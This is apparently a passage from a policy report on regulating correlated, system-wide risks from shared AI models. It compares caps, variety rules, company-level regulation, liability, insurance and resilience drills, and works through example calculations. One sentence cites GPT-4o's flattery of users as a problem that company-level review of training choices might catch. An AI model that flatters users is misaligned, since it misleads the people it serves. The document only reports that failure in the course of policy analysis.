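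Emissions caps work because a company can measure what leaves its chimney or calculate it from the fuel it burns, but nobody can do this for rare AI failures. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10 million conversations would take about 30 million trials without a failure, by the rule of three. A regulator could count reported failures instead, but that would reward companies for looking less hard for them. Permit trading would also be hard to defend. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, but a market in permitted injuries could concentrate those injuries in one group of patients.

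A cap on the expected number of failures would also miss correlated failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, that number was 0.1 a year whether or not the products shared a model.

Regulators could more easily cap how much of one task a single model may handle. For example, they might decide that no model may read more than 40% of a country's mammograms. They would need to know each model's share of the work, including work done by versions that other companies have adapted, but they wouldn't have to count failures. Once a model reached the cap, the next hospital that wanted it couldn't use it, even though the model would be as safe there as anywhere else. Tradable permits would suit this kind of cap better, because the hospitals that lose least by switching models could sell theirs.

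### What variety would cost

A rule could also require a minimum of variety among suppliers. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results. If three models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of decisions, the sum is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

This is also the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same model. It would understate the danger, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. A regulator would also have to run the models on the same set of cases with known answers and count how often they all fail.

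Using a variety of models may mean using weaker ones. Suppose a country takes a million scans a year, and the best model misreads 2% of them while the next best misreads 4%. If a rule moves half of the scans to the weaker model, misreadings rise from 20,000 to 30,000 a year. In return, a breakdown of either model would affect only half the hospitals.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how likely and how damaging a breakdown would be. Let K be the damage if every hospital loses its model at once, measured in ordinary misreadings, and suppose that damage grows with the square of the share of hospitals affected. Each model has a 1% chance of breaking down in a year. With one model, the expected damage is 0.01K. With two, each breakdown does a quarter of the damage, so the expected total is about

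2 × 0.01 × K/4 = 0.005K.

The rule prevents harm equal to 0.005K misreadings but causes 10,000 extra misreadings, so it reduces total harm only if K is above 2 million, the equivalent of misreading every scan in the country for two years. If the second model misread 2.1% of scans instead of 4%, the rule would cause only 500 extra misreadings and reduce total harm once K passed 100,000. Variety can therefore justify using a slightly worse model, but it is a poor reason to use a much worse one.

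Hospitals could avoid the loss of accuracy by using both models on every scan and sending disagreements to a radiologist. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, both models misread about 0.9% of scans and they disagree on about 4.2%. If the radiologist got all the disagreements right, 9,000 misreadings a year would remain, fewer than half as many as with the best model alone. Hospitals would have to pay for a second model and 42,000 extra human readings a year. Keeping the second model only as a backup would be cheaper and help in an outage, but it wouldn't help if the first model started making errors that nobody noticed.

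### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers, whatever models they make. A company would be covered if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. Financial and insurance regulators often regulate companies rather than products, because risky products in those industries change too fast for rules about each one.

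Their case rests partly on the weakness of computing thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill to new training methods and to the extra computing it did before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at maths and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold that California was then considering. The amount of computing is also harder to establish than annual spending, because regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs that the developer restarted, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

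Company-level rules would suit some kinds of aggregate harm. A regulator could ask OpenAI about the combined effect of all its models on all its users, including old models that no longer count as advanced. It could also examine decisions that no test of a model would reveal. For example, asking which user ratings the company trains on would have been useful in the case of GPT-4o's flattery.

However, Ball and Ramakrishnan designed the proposal to address the novel dangers of the most advanced systems, not the risks of widespread everyday use. A spending threshold could miss a company that does little research but puts a cheap downloaded model into thousands of products. A regulator could add a second trigger based on the number of users, as the Digital Services Act does. Even so, each company can answer only for itself, so the regulator would have to compare companies to find the errors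 they share.

A single body that all the developers had to join could make that comparison. In July 2026 the US government was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea is modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare proposes that an AI equivalent should bind every leading developer, and that developers could appeal its decisions to the supervising agency and then to federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development, but the article argues that careful design can limit both risks.

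### Making companies pay

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, prefer liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They argue that working backwards from everything an AI system might do wrong is too complicated, and that human overseers will seldom catch rare failures, even in a representative sample. Liability gives a company a reason to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it if something goes wrong. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and the companies that use their models, according to where the harm came from.

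In principle, a developer's liability grows with the scale of use. A developer whose model injures one user in a million pays for one injury if the model has a million users and for 1,000 if it has a billion. Nobody has to predict the injuries or set a cap, and the developer gains from every injury it prevents.

But victims have to prove that the product caused their injury. Suppose 3,000 of a chatbot's users develop psychosis in a year, and 2,000 would have done so anyway. The chatbot has multiplied the risk by R = 1.5, and without further evidence the chance that it caused any particular case is

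(R − 1) / R = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 33%.

Courts in many countries ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury. On these figures, all 3,000 people would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 1,000 cases it caused. If there were 5,000 cases, R would be 2.5 and the chance that the chatbot caused any one case would be 60%, so all 5,000 people could win, although the chatbot caused only 3,000 cases. Transcripts can provide better evidence than these averages because they show what the chatbot said to a particular person. This gives victims of chatbots an advantage over most victims of drugs.

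Lawmakers and judges have sometimes made proof easier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect or its role in an injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 1980, a Californian court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, because they could not show which company had made the pills. A similar rule could help a patient who knows that an AI model misled her doctor but doesn't know which model it was. Neither change helps where the law recognises no injury, as with a small rise in loneliness or a narrower range of research.

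### Why insurers worry about shared models

Insurance would spread the cost, and insurers could insist on safety measures before they sell a policy, as they do with sprinklers and fire alarms. Their business depends on claims arriving more or less independently. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. On average it will get 100 claims. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from that average, is

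√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)),

where N is the number of policies, p is the chance of a claim and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and money for 150 claims will almost always be enough. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 100. The average hasn't changed, but the insurer now needs a much larger reserve, and selling more policies that depend on the same model hardly reduces the risk per policy.

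The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could bear a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

American law requires every nuclear operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if any operator's accident costs more than its insurance covers. AI developers could set up a similar fund, which would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But if a failure hit the whole industry, every contributor might be short of money at the same time, and taxpayers would probably have to pay the rest.

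### Preparing for harm without predicting it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make resilience their main aim. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They therefore favour measures that help under many assumptions, such as better defences against hacking, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and competition between developers. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because many products would then depend on the same few models.

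Financial regulators already work partly on this principle. British banks and insurers have had to identify their most important services, decide how long a disruption customers could tolerate, and show that they can recover within that time. Bailey wrote that this approach assumes disruption will happen. The Bank of England was also considering whether some essential systems should have a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum service if the normal one failed. Such a facility would help after an AI failure, a flood or a cyberattack, so nobody would need to predict the cause.

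A regulator can measure this kind of resilience with a drill. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for one day a year and record how long patients wait, how many mistakes staff make and how long it takes to clear the backlog. If several hospitals held the drill on the same day, they would also find out whether they were all relying on the same agency nurses.

Resilience does less for the people a failure harms first, because it mostly limits what happens next. Spare capacity also costs money in every year without a disaster, so competitive firms will tend to cut it unless a rule stops them all. Slow change is a harder problem because it can erode the ability to recover. Hospitals can fall back on their staff only while enough of them still know how to do the work. Repeated drills could at least detect the loss. If the backlog took one day to clear in the first year and five days in the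 fourth, the hospital would know it was losing the skill while it still employed people who could teach it.

### How the options compare

| Option | What it acts on | Data it needs | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Simultaneous outages and herd behaviour | Which firms use which model, their backup plans, suppliers' spare capacity | Central banks, within finance |
| Critical-supplier rules | Outages at a shared supplier | Registers of contracts, including subcontractors | Financial regulators in the EU; in the UK, the Treasury and regulators |
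| Cap on total failures | Rare failures multiplied by use | Amount of use and failure rates for every provider | Nobody without a new law |
| Share cap or variety rule | Monoculture | Each model's share of decisions; results on the same test cases | Mostly regulators with new powers; public buyers for their own purchases |
| Company-level rules | Combined effects of one company's models | Spending, user numbers, internal records | The EU and some US states, in part |
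| Liability and insurance | Injuries that victims can trace | Evidence of harm, its cause and the model involved | Courts and insurers |
| Resilience | Sudden failures of any origin | Results of drills, recovery times | Firms, sector regulators, governments |

No option in the table deals well with slow changes in how people think and relate to one another. Caps apply only to things that can be counted, courts require an injury, and stress tests and drills are built around sudden events. Company-level rules come closest, because a regulator could require a large developer to measure its effect on users' lives and to change the product if their lives got worse. But these rules would not cover changes caused by everyone using AI, whichever company's product they choose.

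Outages of a shared model are the easiest to address, because regulators can find out who depends on the model without evaluating its answers. Correlated errors are harder, because someone has to assemble test cases and establish the right answers. A rule that requires a variety of models but measures variety only by market share could therefore appear to work while the models kept making the same mistakes.

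Finding a regulator with the authority to limit total risk is harder than finding a method for doing it. Central banks have a duty to protect the whole financial system and the legal power to question every large firm in it. Few other sectors have an equivalent, and no regulator covers a model that fails in banks, hospitals and schools at the same time. Some public bodies could begin without new laws. For example, a national health service that pays for software in hundreds of hospitals can ask every supplier which model its product uses, require backups that use different models, and hold the first drill once the suppliers have answered.
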